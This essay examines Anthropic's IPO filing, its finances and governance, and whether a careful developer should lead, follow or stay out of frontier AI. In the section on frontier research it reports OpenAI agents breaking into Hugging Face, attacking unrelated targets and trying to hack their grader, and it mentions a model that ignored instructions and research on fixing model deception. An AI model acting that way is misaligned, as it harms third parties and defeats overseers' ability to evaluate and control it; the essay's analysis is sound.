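### Why delay is expensive

A drug or an aircraft can earn money for decades after its developer has paid for the research, but AI models become outdated much faster. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites a disclosure that models released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue. That share amounts to more than $13.5 billion.

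Anthropic would not lose all of this if its next model came late, because customers would keep using the current one until a rival offered something better. Growth might then slow, as it did in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes that slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, but Anthropic was also short of capacity and could not serve all its customers. Even if he is right, a few months of relative weakness slowed growth but did not stop it.

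That shortage makes a pause in training cheaper than it first appears. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of extra short-term computing for the third quarter, at well above its long-term rates. A company in that position can use chips to serve paying customers as soon as a training run frees them. The pause costs it money some months later, if competitors have a new model and it does not.

Safety research uses the same pool of chips as training and paying customers, and Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware. The company therefore cannot train with or sell the chip time it spends testing a model for dangerous behaviour. Enforcing its terms of service also costs money. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking those terms, or about $2 billion of the $33 billion it earned in the first nine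 months.

Anthropic's plans for growth add to the pressure. By Mowshowitz's account of the filing, the core of the business plan is to have Claude do more and more of the work of building its successors, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that in the filing's risk section, Anthropic warns that new models could then follow one another too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

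### Cash in hand and the danger of buying too early

Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 in its S-1, but this figure is a poor measure of the company's condition because about $72.4 billion of it comes from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, so when the company's valuation rises, its accountants record a larger debt even though no money leaves the company.

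Anthropic had used up very little cash. At the end of June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The total, $131.7 billion, was 93 per cent of all the money it had ever raised. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

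In Anthropic's IPO, the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, of which the company was to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it was the largest stock market debut ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. The company's share of the proceeds, added to the roughly $132 billion it held at the end of September, gives it about $211 billion.

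With that much, Anthropic could meet its committed payments for about two years with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Nobody expects that, but it shows that the company could survive a delay of several months. In a message on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The board has the money to keep that promise for the next year or two. But the later commitments are much larger than the reserve, and only rising revenue can pay for them.

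In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described how ordering too much computing for the following years could bankrupt Anthropic. The company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If it assumed that this would continue, it would expect revenue of $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If it ordered computing to match and revenue came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late, which would leave the company with $100 billion of income to meet $1 trillion of bills.

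Amodei was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would adopt it. A developer has to order computing capacity before it knows how fast demand will grow. By this account, a company that is right about how powerful AI will become can still ruin itself by buying that capacity a year too soon.

Ordering too little capacity also causes problems. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers running into usage limits and outages by April 2026, and the $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity followed in the summer. Anthropic has since ordered much more. The increase is less reckless than it looks, because purchase commitments rose 5.7-fold between December and September while revenue rose about 7.5-fold from the $9 billion annual rate that Anthropic gives for the end of 2025. But this comparison leaves out the leases, which are larger than the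 purchase commitments and bind the company for longer.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders expected commercial pressure and designed the company so that shareholders could not force its decisions. One protection is its status as a public benefit corporation. The company's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and Delaware law requires its directors to also weigh the interests of other people the company affects. This allows the directors to turn down profitable business. The company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for that reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

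The law does not require them to do so. Only shareholders can sue directors for striking the wrong balance, and only if they own enough stock. A member of the public who thought Anthropic was endangering the world would have no claim. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. The company was worth about $2 trillion when trading opened, so any discount was hard to see.

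The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more practical power. Its five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect four of the seven directors and can remove them. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei or stop a training run themselves. They would have to persuade the board to act or replace the directors they elected.

The founders decide most other questions. The seven of them jointly own a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes and also counts in the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. Amazon, one of the largest investors, has no votes and no seat on the board. A founder can sell or give away up to 98 per cent of the stock they held at the listing and still keep a vote. This means the founders need not care much about the share price, and four people with almost no money at stake could control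 a company worth $2 trillion.

The founders cannot choose or dismiss the trust's directors by themselves, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters and mostly in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. Anthropic had already said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

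If the four trust-elected directors voted to halt a run, neither public shareholders nor the founders alone could stop them. Founders and employees united against the halt might be able to remove the trust's power. If instead the founders wanted to stop a run and a majority of directors wanted to continue, the founders would have to persuade the trustees. The arrangement protects Anthropic well against impatient shareholders, but much less well if the founders come to think that speed is worth the risk.

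The trust becomes more important as the founders leave. If fewer than three remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, and regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors, though Nasdaq's ordinary rules would reserve that seat for someone independent of management.

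Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, take a harsher view. *What could be more topical on the EAF* sets out the argument that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that the need to raise money and keep up with competitors drives most real decisions. The voting rules in the S-1 give investors almost no formal power, which answers part of this criticism but not the point about money. The company would still owe Amazon $110 billion if the board voted unanimously to halt all training.

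Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other ways to put pressure on Anthropic. Their cloud services brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and all three develop competing models. Anthropic acknowledges that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

### OpenAI's route from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began with what looked like a stronger protection. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns (at 100 times their investment for the first investors) and left a nonprofit board in charge. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

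In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, as did OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff and investors' money.

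OpenAI then changed its structure to suit investors. In December 2024 it proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees and others objected, and after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Investors still had leverage, because the Japanese group SoftBank could have cut its investment by $10 billion or more if OpenAI had not converted by the end of the year. The conversion took effect in October 2025 and removed the limits on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

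On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints OpenAI's whole board, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general, directors deciding a question of safety or security must consider only the mission, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests.

The foundation is less independent than Anthropic's trustees, though, who have no such financial stake in their company. Most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so it grows richer as the company does, and at the time of the conversion nearly the same people sat on both boards. Anthropic has also raised far more from the public than OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares, and it did so without giving its new shareholders control.

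During OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Investors would find it harder to force Anthropic's board to reverse a decision, because few of them have a meaningful vote. Employees might not find it harder, because they hold most of the company's 1.77 billion outstanding stock options and a board that stopped a training run would need them to stay.

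## Choosing between leading, following and staying out

Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars because it chose to train and sell frontier models. Someone with the same worries about AI could instead stay slightly behind the leaders, do safety research on models others have built, evaluate other companies' models, or campaign against frontier training.

| Option | What it costs | What it makes possible | How it fails |
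|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the frontier | Billions of dollars a year, soon tens of billions | Studying the newest models first; influence over rivals and lawmakers | Rivals speed up, and the need for revenue rewards haste |
| Follow closely | Less, but still billions | Research on strong models without setting the pace | Customers prefer the leader, or the follower drifts into the lead |
| Research without frontier training | As little as thousands of dollars per study | Methods that anyone can check and use | Methods do not work on larger models, or developers ignore them |
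| Evaluate others' models | Salaries, and dependence on developers for access | Independent warnings | Developers refuse access or release the model anyway |
| Campaign against training | Staff and publicity | Rules that bind every developer | Governments do not act, or only careful developers stop |

Leading is expensive even for a company with many customers. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Its loss in the most recent quarter was about $13.5 billion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, after initially seeking $30 billion at a higher valuation in September.

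A leading developer can still hold a model back. In September OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model often ignored instructions. Abandoning it was easier because OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The research case for leading depends on three claims: some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable models, researchers can't study it without access to such models, and they can get good enough access only by working for a company that trains them. There is now strong evidence for the first claim, but much less for the third.

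Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking, so he compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine for such research. His main example is an incident that began in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

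His argument is awkward for Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it had to build large models because safety research needed them. If researchers could learn so little about alignment from those models, research was a weak reason to build them at the time. Anthropic could answer that some methods already needed large models, such as constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. It could also answer that a company has to start early to be at the frontier when the models become worth studying. The second answer is plausible, but it means Anthropic spent years competing for access that was mainly valuable later.

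Much useful work uses small models whose weights anyone can download. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do such work. The researchers gave Claude agents ten alignment failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, trained the models, checked their scores on several public safety benchmarks at once and tried again. They also had to keep the models' general abilities largely intact. The researchers rated each method by how much it closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

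The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the researchers had held back, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The comparison with humans may have been uneven, since the agents refined their methods by repeated testing, while the human entries were ideas from experienced researchers.

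This kind of research can be very cheap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine Claude agents worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may one day face a similar problem when supervising AI more capable than they are. Anthropic reports that after a combined 800 hours of work, costing about $18,000, the agents reached a score of 0.97, where 1 means doing as well as a model trained on correct answers. The researchers published their code, so a university group could repeat the work.

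However, both studies relied on a frontier model, Claude, to do the research. Even cheap safety research may therefore now depend on expensive training runs, though not necessarily the safety group's own, since researchers can pay to use Claude without training it. A model 4.7 times the size of a small one is also far from the frontier, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure. A benchmark for a swarm whose members sacrifice themselves for one another would be much harder to write.

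Outsiders can study frontier models too, but they need the developer's permission and often its chips, and they can study only what the developer has chosen to build. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei now wants every frontier developer to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. Governments have not filled the gap. Transformer described government evaluations as broken in the headline of its April 2026 article, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

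The case for frontier access is therefore strongest for a researcher deciding whether to join a company that would train the models anyway. It is weaker for a founder, who would add another competitor to get access that existing developers could provide.

Some groups avoid frontier training because they want a different kind of AI. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, the start-up Conjecture has investigated designs that limit what a system can do and make it reason in ways people can follow. The nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. Even if such designs work, they will do little to reduce the danger unless the leading developers choose to adopt them or governments require it.

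Campaigners can work without chips or a developer's permission, but they have to persuade people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that reading an essay about what AI will do cannot compare with seeing an AI do it. If he is right, campaigners get much of their best evidence from the companies they want to stop. Some of their most credible witnesses also come from those companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told WIRED that people broadly agreed the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity", and called for more coordination between companies and governments.

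### Following closely, and what Anthropic said about it

For several years, many people who cared about AI safety believed that Anthropic had chosen to follow. In a 2023 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter, when ChatGPT came out and Google responded. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said the company should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" rather than race ahead or try to build far bigger models than others did. This could mean staying slightly behind the leaders, or keeping level with them without trying to pull away.

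Some people got the impression of a firmer commitment in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had committed to not advancing the frontier. One of the company's critics says that another early investor, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen, who talked with Amodei at length in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up.

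Anthropic's first releases fitted that description. It held back the original Claude, and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model outperformed its peers. Claude 3 did better than GPT-4 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but only slightly better on most other tests, and it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. OpenAI had released the original GPT-4 a year earlier and was certain to have something better on the way. Anthropic could still say on those results that it was following.

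Anthropic can no longer say that it doesn't advance the frontier, because some of its 2026 models have done so. People still disagree about whether it broke a promise, changed its mind without saying so, or never made a promise.

The charge is more serious because of a leaked pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Critics say Amodei cannot have meant this while also intending to stay behind. Branwen thinks he could have, because two companies might settle at the frontier, each with improvements in reserve. A third that spent $10 billion to join them would lose its money, since the leaders could cut prices or release the models they had been holding back. Anthropic could then stay ahead of newcomers without ever selling the best model. Branwen's account is coherent, but the critics doubt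 that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to sell a substantially better product than its main rival.

Anthropic's staff have given a different account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the company, said that before he joined he never thought Anthropic had ruled out advancing the state of the art. He understood its strategy was to think carefully about releases and advance capabilities where this helped safety. He said the Responsible Scaling Policy had made the strategy more definite since 2023, because Anthropic would build and release models only within its safety commitments. Other employees have said that staying behind was an unofficial priority for a time but never a commitment.

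In a November 2026 essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei defends Anthropic's broader record, writing that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also accepts that a company can run a race to the top from second place, which Mowshowitz thinks weakens the case for leading.

No written promise by Anthropic to stay behind the frontier has surfaced, so the claim that it broke one is unproven. But several people with no obvious reason to mishear Amodei came away with much the same impression, and some of them were deciding whether to support the company. Even on the kindest reading, Anthropic benefited from a misunderstanding that it was slow to correct. Anyone deciding whether to fund or join such a company would do well to ask for its policy on the frontier in writing.

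Some critics think Anthropic could have stayed behind the leaders and survived by competing on the design of its products, and that a model 25 per cent worse might earn nearly as much. Following is technically possible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer. But following may not be very profitable. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so customers evidently switch quickly when a better one appears. A follower also has to compete with the leaders' cheaper products, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI sells at a fifth of the price of its flagship. And a follower close enough to attract the leaders' customers gives the leaders a reason to hurry, which it hoped to avoid by staying behind.

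### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with his OpenAI colleague Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Fortune (2024) reported. Its founding principle was that a company with no customers can't lose them to a rival. On its website, SSI promises a single product, a safe superintelligence, and states that its business model keeps safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It still plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

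Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion, and Nvidia put in another $5 billion in July 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). SSI has about 50 employees. By mid-November 2026, 29 months after its founding, it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

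A famous researcher can raise $8 billion with nothing to sell, but that may not be enough. OpenAI expected to spend more than three times as much on training in 2026 alone. Sutskever argued in the interview with Patel that the gap was smaller than it looked, because SSI's rivals spend heavily on serving customers, sales staff and product features, and divide the rest among many projects. New ideas also don't always need enormous computers. In 2017, the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 GPUs for any single experiment. When Patel pointed out that OpenAI was said to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total by then, Sutskever replied that it depended on what a company did with the compute. He conceded that building the very best system takes more compute.

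SSI has since needed more compute. In a July 2025 message to staff and investors, Sutskever said, "We have the compute" (Safe Superintelligence, 2025). Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that a year later SSI took investment from Nvidia to scale up its research, and that it expects to have ten times as much compute within twelve months.

Sutskever has no customers to satisfy, but he still has investors to answer to. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that some of them were thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a product. It also suggested that Nvidia would probably get its money back through SSI's chip purchases. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said publicly that a model was about to appear, but none did. If investors were pressing for a launch, Sutskever has so far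 been able to refuse.

His own doubts may matter more. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe." He liked staying out of what he called the market's rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But the work might take longer than he expected, and he had come to think it was important for the public to see powerful AI before it becomes overwhelming. Even the direct route would involve a gradual release. Patel added that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. SSI avoids commercial pressure by releasing nothing, but it also goes without that kind of correction.

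SSI has shown that a developer can put off selling for more than two years, but nobody outside the company can tell how good its models are, so it is not yet clear that a developer can reach the frontier that way. FutureSearch expects SSI to have a frontier-class model in about April 2031 and gives a 42 per cent chance that it will show the public nothing before the end of 2028. Other safety researchers have had no paper to learn from and no model to test. Nvidia (2026) says it got "rare access" to the research before investing, but Nvidia also sells SSI its chips.

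## Estimating whether a careful developer lowers the total risk

Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic made opposite choices about customers, but the founders of both thought their company would make the world safer. That is a claim about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if a developer takes part and what would happen if it stayed out. Amodei makes this comparison explicitly when he describes Anthropic's purpose as leaving the overall risk from AI lower than if the company had never existed. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so the two sides have to argue about what would have happened.

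### The argument for taking part

Amodei's essays contain the fullest version of the argument, which has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer does.
2. The careful developer's models are less dangerous than the ones its rivals would build.
3. Its presence at the frontier makes rivals more careful and improves public policy.
4. Those gains are larger than the harm it does by speeding up the field.

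In support of the first premise, Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that enough data and computation almost produce it by themselves. He writes that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on.

On the second premise, Amodei argues that a developer's choices change the odds of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer chose. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how the developer trained it, how well the developer can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. The third premise is the race to the top. On the fourth, Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates the field, but says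 that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. He doesn't quantify the acceleration or the gains, so a reader can't check which is larger.

His promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible covers only the case where the second premise fails. Anthropic could correctly believe that safe AI is possible and still raise the total risk by pushing other developers to hurry, and the promise would not require it to stop.

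### "Someone else will build it"

The first premise is older than Anthropic. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI seven months later. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn mainly from the lawsuit between the two men.

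In a January 2016 email published by Internal Tech Emails, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who also considered himself careful, told Musk that OpenAI's approach was very dangerous and "may increase the risk to the world". He objected at least partly to OpenAI's plan to share its work openly. Five years later, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leadership. By July 2023 Musk was building his own competitor, and Hagy (2023) reported that he and Altman both cited the danger of extinction as their reason for racing to build a superintelligence that shared human interests.

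So people who distrusted the existing AI developers have repeatedly started new ones. Amodei and Musk can use the same argument to justify Anthropic and xAI. The premise that others will build AI anyway can still be true, but it is partly self-fulfilling, since some of those others are companies whose founders reasoned the same way. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes the resulting split between a camp that thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and a camp that wants nobody to race.

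The premise could also mean either that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, which is easy to believe, or that somebody will build it nearly as soon, which is what the argument requires. One critic of the leading companies guesses that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the world would gain five to ten years, because most other developers follow their lead. The critic's example is OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had experimented with the idea, but companies invested heavily in it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. By this reasoning, DeepSeek can follow the leaders within a few months, but that is little evidence of how fast it would move alone.

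Governments might also slow all developers at once, because the data centres needed for frontier training are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. If a treaty froze compute while algorithms kept improving at that rate, progress that would otherwise take five years would take about twelve. The delay might be longer, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms, or shorter, if developers hid their training.

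Amodei answers that no one can persuade authoritarian states to stop, because the technology is too valuable and enforcement too weak. He does think democracies can slow down somewhat by denying those states chips and using the resulting lead to proceed more cautiously. If so, the disagreement is over how far people can change the pace. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei currently calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, so it is hard to tell how much he would still oppose one if a treaty were workable.

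The first premise is close to certain for a single company deciding whether to leave in December 2026, because OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would all continue. It would be much less certain if the leading companies stopped together.

### Whether safety researchers sped AI up

The first premise was also weaker when these companies were starting out. Critics say Anthropic's founders did a lot to bring about the race they now call inevitable. Much of the evidence comes from journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

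Amodei helped to lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. His interest in language models began with safety work on training AI from human feedback, for which he wanted models good enough to hold a real conversation about human values. GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters, persuaded him that scaling up language models might be the fastest route to general AI. By Hao's account, he argued that OpenAI should scale them as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to give itself more time. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, when researchers still considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, which they thought was more scientific and predictable. Amodei got his way, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

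OpenAI offered GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 instead of holding its lead in reserve. Hao reports that Altman had already decided on the release while letting dissenters believe they had a say. The safety researchers had won the lead but did not control how it was used.

GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked for more resources too, but their executives refused until ChatGPT appeared. Chinese companies were interested but didn't change their plans. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody outside OpenAI committed money on that scale before ChatGPT. One critic, who has supported new safety researchers through a training programme, guesses that OpenAI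 caused a product like ChatGPT to arrive at least a few years earlier, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), agrees that Anthropic's researchers helped to accelerate AI, and mentions Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He wrote this as he was joining the company, so it is not only Anthropic's opponents who make the claim. The dispute is mostly about whether the acceleration did harm.

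Scott Alexander, who has blogged about AI risk for many years, imagines a world in which nobody who cared about the problem had founded an AI company. Chips would have kept getting cheaper (training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs about $20), so someone would eventually have built large language models. He supposes that the leaders would be Google without DeepMind, Meta and Baidu, that they would be one to five years behind today's leaders, and that none of them would take the danger seriously. Alexander can't say whether it was worth giving up those years for companies that have alignment teams and chief executives who are at least mildly worried, but he doesn't understand why so many critics are sure it wasn't.

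He also argues that the extra time would mostly have gone unused. Public discussion of AI risk inspired Altman and the others, so a fair version of his imaginary world has to leave out that discussion too. That requirement seems too strict. Safety researchers could have discussed the risk and also opposed scaling, as Timnit Gebru did at Google, where she lost her job after co-writing a paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models. But they would have had little to experiment on, which is why Amodei thinks even a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little.

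Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI and later served as an Anthropic trustee, has defended the acceleration on other grounds. If AI research had gone slowly while chips improved, a developer could later have scaled up suddenly, with more disruptive results. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Christiano guesses that avoiding it did more good than the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that the rush to scale also led Nvidia to make more chips, which restored some of the overhang.

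Hao gives good evidence that OpenAI moved well before anyone else was willing to, and that safety-minded people pushed it to do so. The evidence is much less useful for estimating how long the others would have waited. It also doesn't settle what someone should do now, when several companies are already at the frontier and the lost years can't be recovered. But it does give a reason to distrust people who say something will happen anyway when they are about to do it themselves.

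### How much difference care makes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the second premise. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who build AI smarter than themselves will, by default, lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Their central claim covers any group anywhere that uses "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site), so a conscientious developer using those techniques would fail like the rest. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that they want even companies with safety in their names, such as Safe Superintelligence, to shut down, and that they do not offer building more slowly as an alternative.

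Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. The argument depends on the assumption that a powerful AI will pursue one narrow goal and seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found actual models to be far more psychologically complicated, and that in ten years of working with AI he has often seen tidy theories about it turn out to be wrong.

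His critics answer that today's models may be manageable only because they are still weak. Evidence from them might not apply to systems that can outwit their testers, and developers may get only one attempt with those systems. Even if one company builds a powerful AI that doesn't seek power, another may be able to build a stronger, power-seeking one with less effort.

Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem in time. He still thinks Anthropic is good on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. These judgments are compatible because a careful developer can be very dangerous and still be less dangerous than the company that would take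 its place.

### Influence, legitimacy and talent

There is some evidence on whether rivals copy a careful developer's practices, which a later section examines. The effect on governments is harder to establish. Supporters think that governments listen to a company building frontier models when they would not listen to campaigners, and that its warnings carry more weight because they run against its interests. Critics think that such a company also makes the whole industry look respectable, so politicians who see conscientious people in charge may regulate AI developers like promising start-ups, when they would otherwise have treated them like private citizens building weapons of mass destruction. One critic, asked to score AI companies' effect on the future per dollar spent, gave the average company −100 and Anthropic −75. But the critic also saw a substantial chance that Anthropic was the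 worst of them, because its partial concern for safety might reassure people enough to block good laws.

Anthropic's lobbying is evidence for both views. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety bill, Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, warned that it could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations and endanger smaller companies. The bill's author called this misleading because the bill applied only to companies that spent over $100 million on computing for final training runs. But Amodei now wants federal safety law to leave states free to go further, which Mowshowitz strongly supports.

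A careful developer also hires people who would otherwise work elsewhere. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too many of those who care most about AI risk. This concentration may encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave governments and nonprofits short of staff. He adds that anyone who imagines a world without Anthropic should also consider what its employees would do instead. Some would campaign, and others would presumably work at OpenAI or Google and make those companies a little safer.

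Alexander sees a larger benefit in having sympathetic people inside the companies. He suspects the outcome may depend on something like a meeting, held when progress is fastest, where OpenAI's executives decide whether to assign 10 or 20 per cent of their AI workers to alignment research. Executives who see alignment as something respectable colleagues care about might choose the higher figure. If he's right, influence that looks trivial now could matter a great deal later, but nobody can measure it beforehand.

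### A break-even calculation

Invented numbers can show how these disagreements fit together. Suppose that if a rival builds powerful AI first, there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the careful developer does, there is a 10 per cent chance, and it has one chance in four of being first. The 20 per cent is not outlandish, since Amodei has himself spoken of a 10 or 20 per cent risk that things go wrong. If the careful developer stays out, the total risk is 20 per cent. If it takes part, the total is

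$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 20\% = 17.5\%$$

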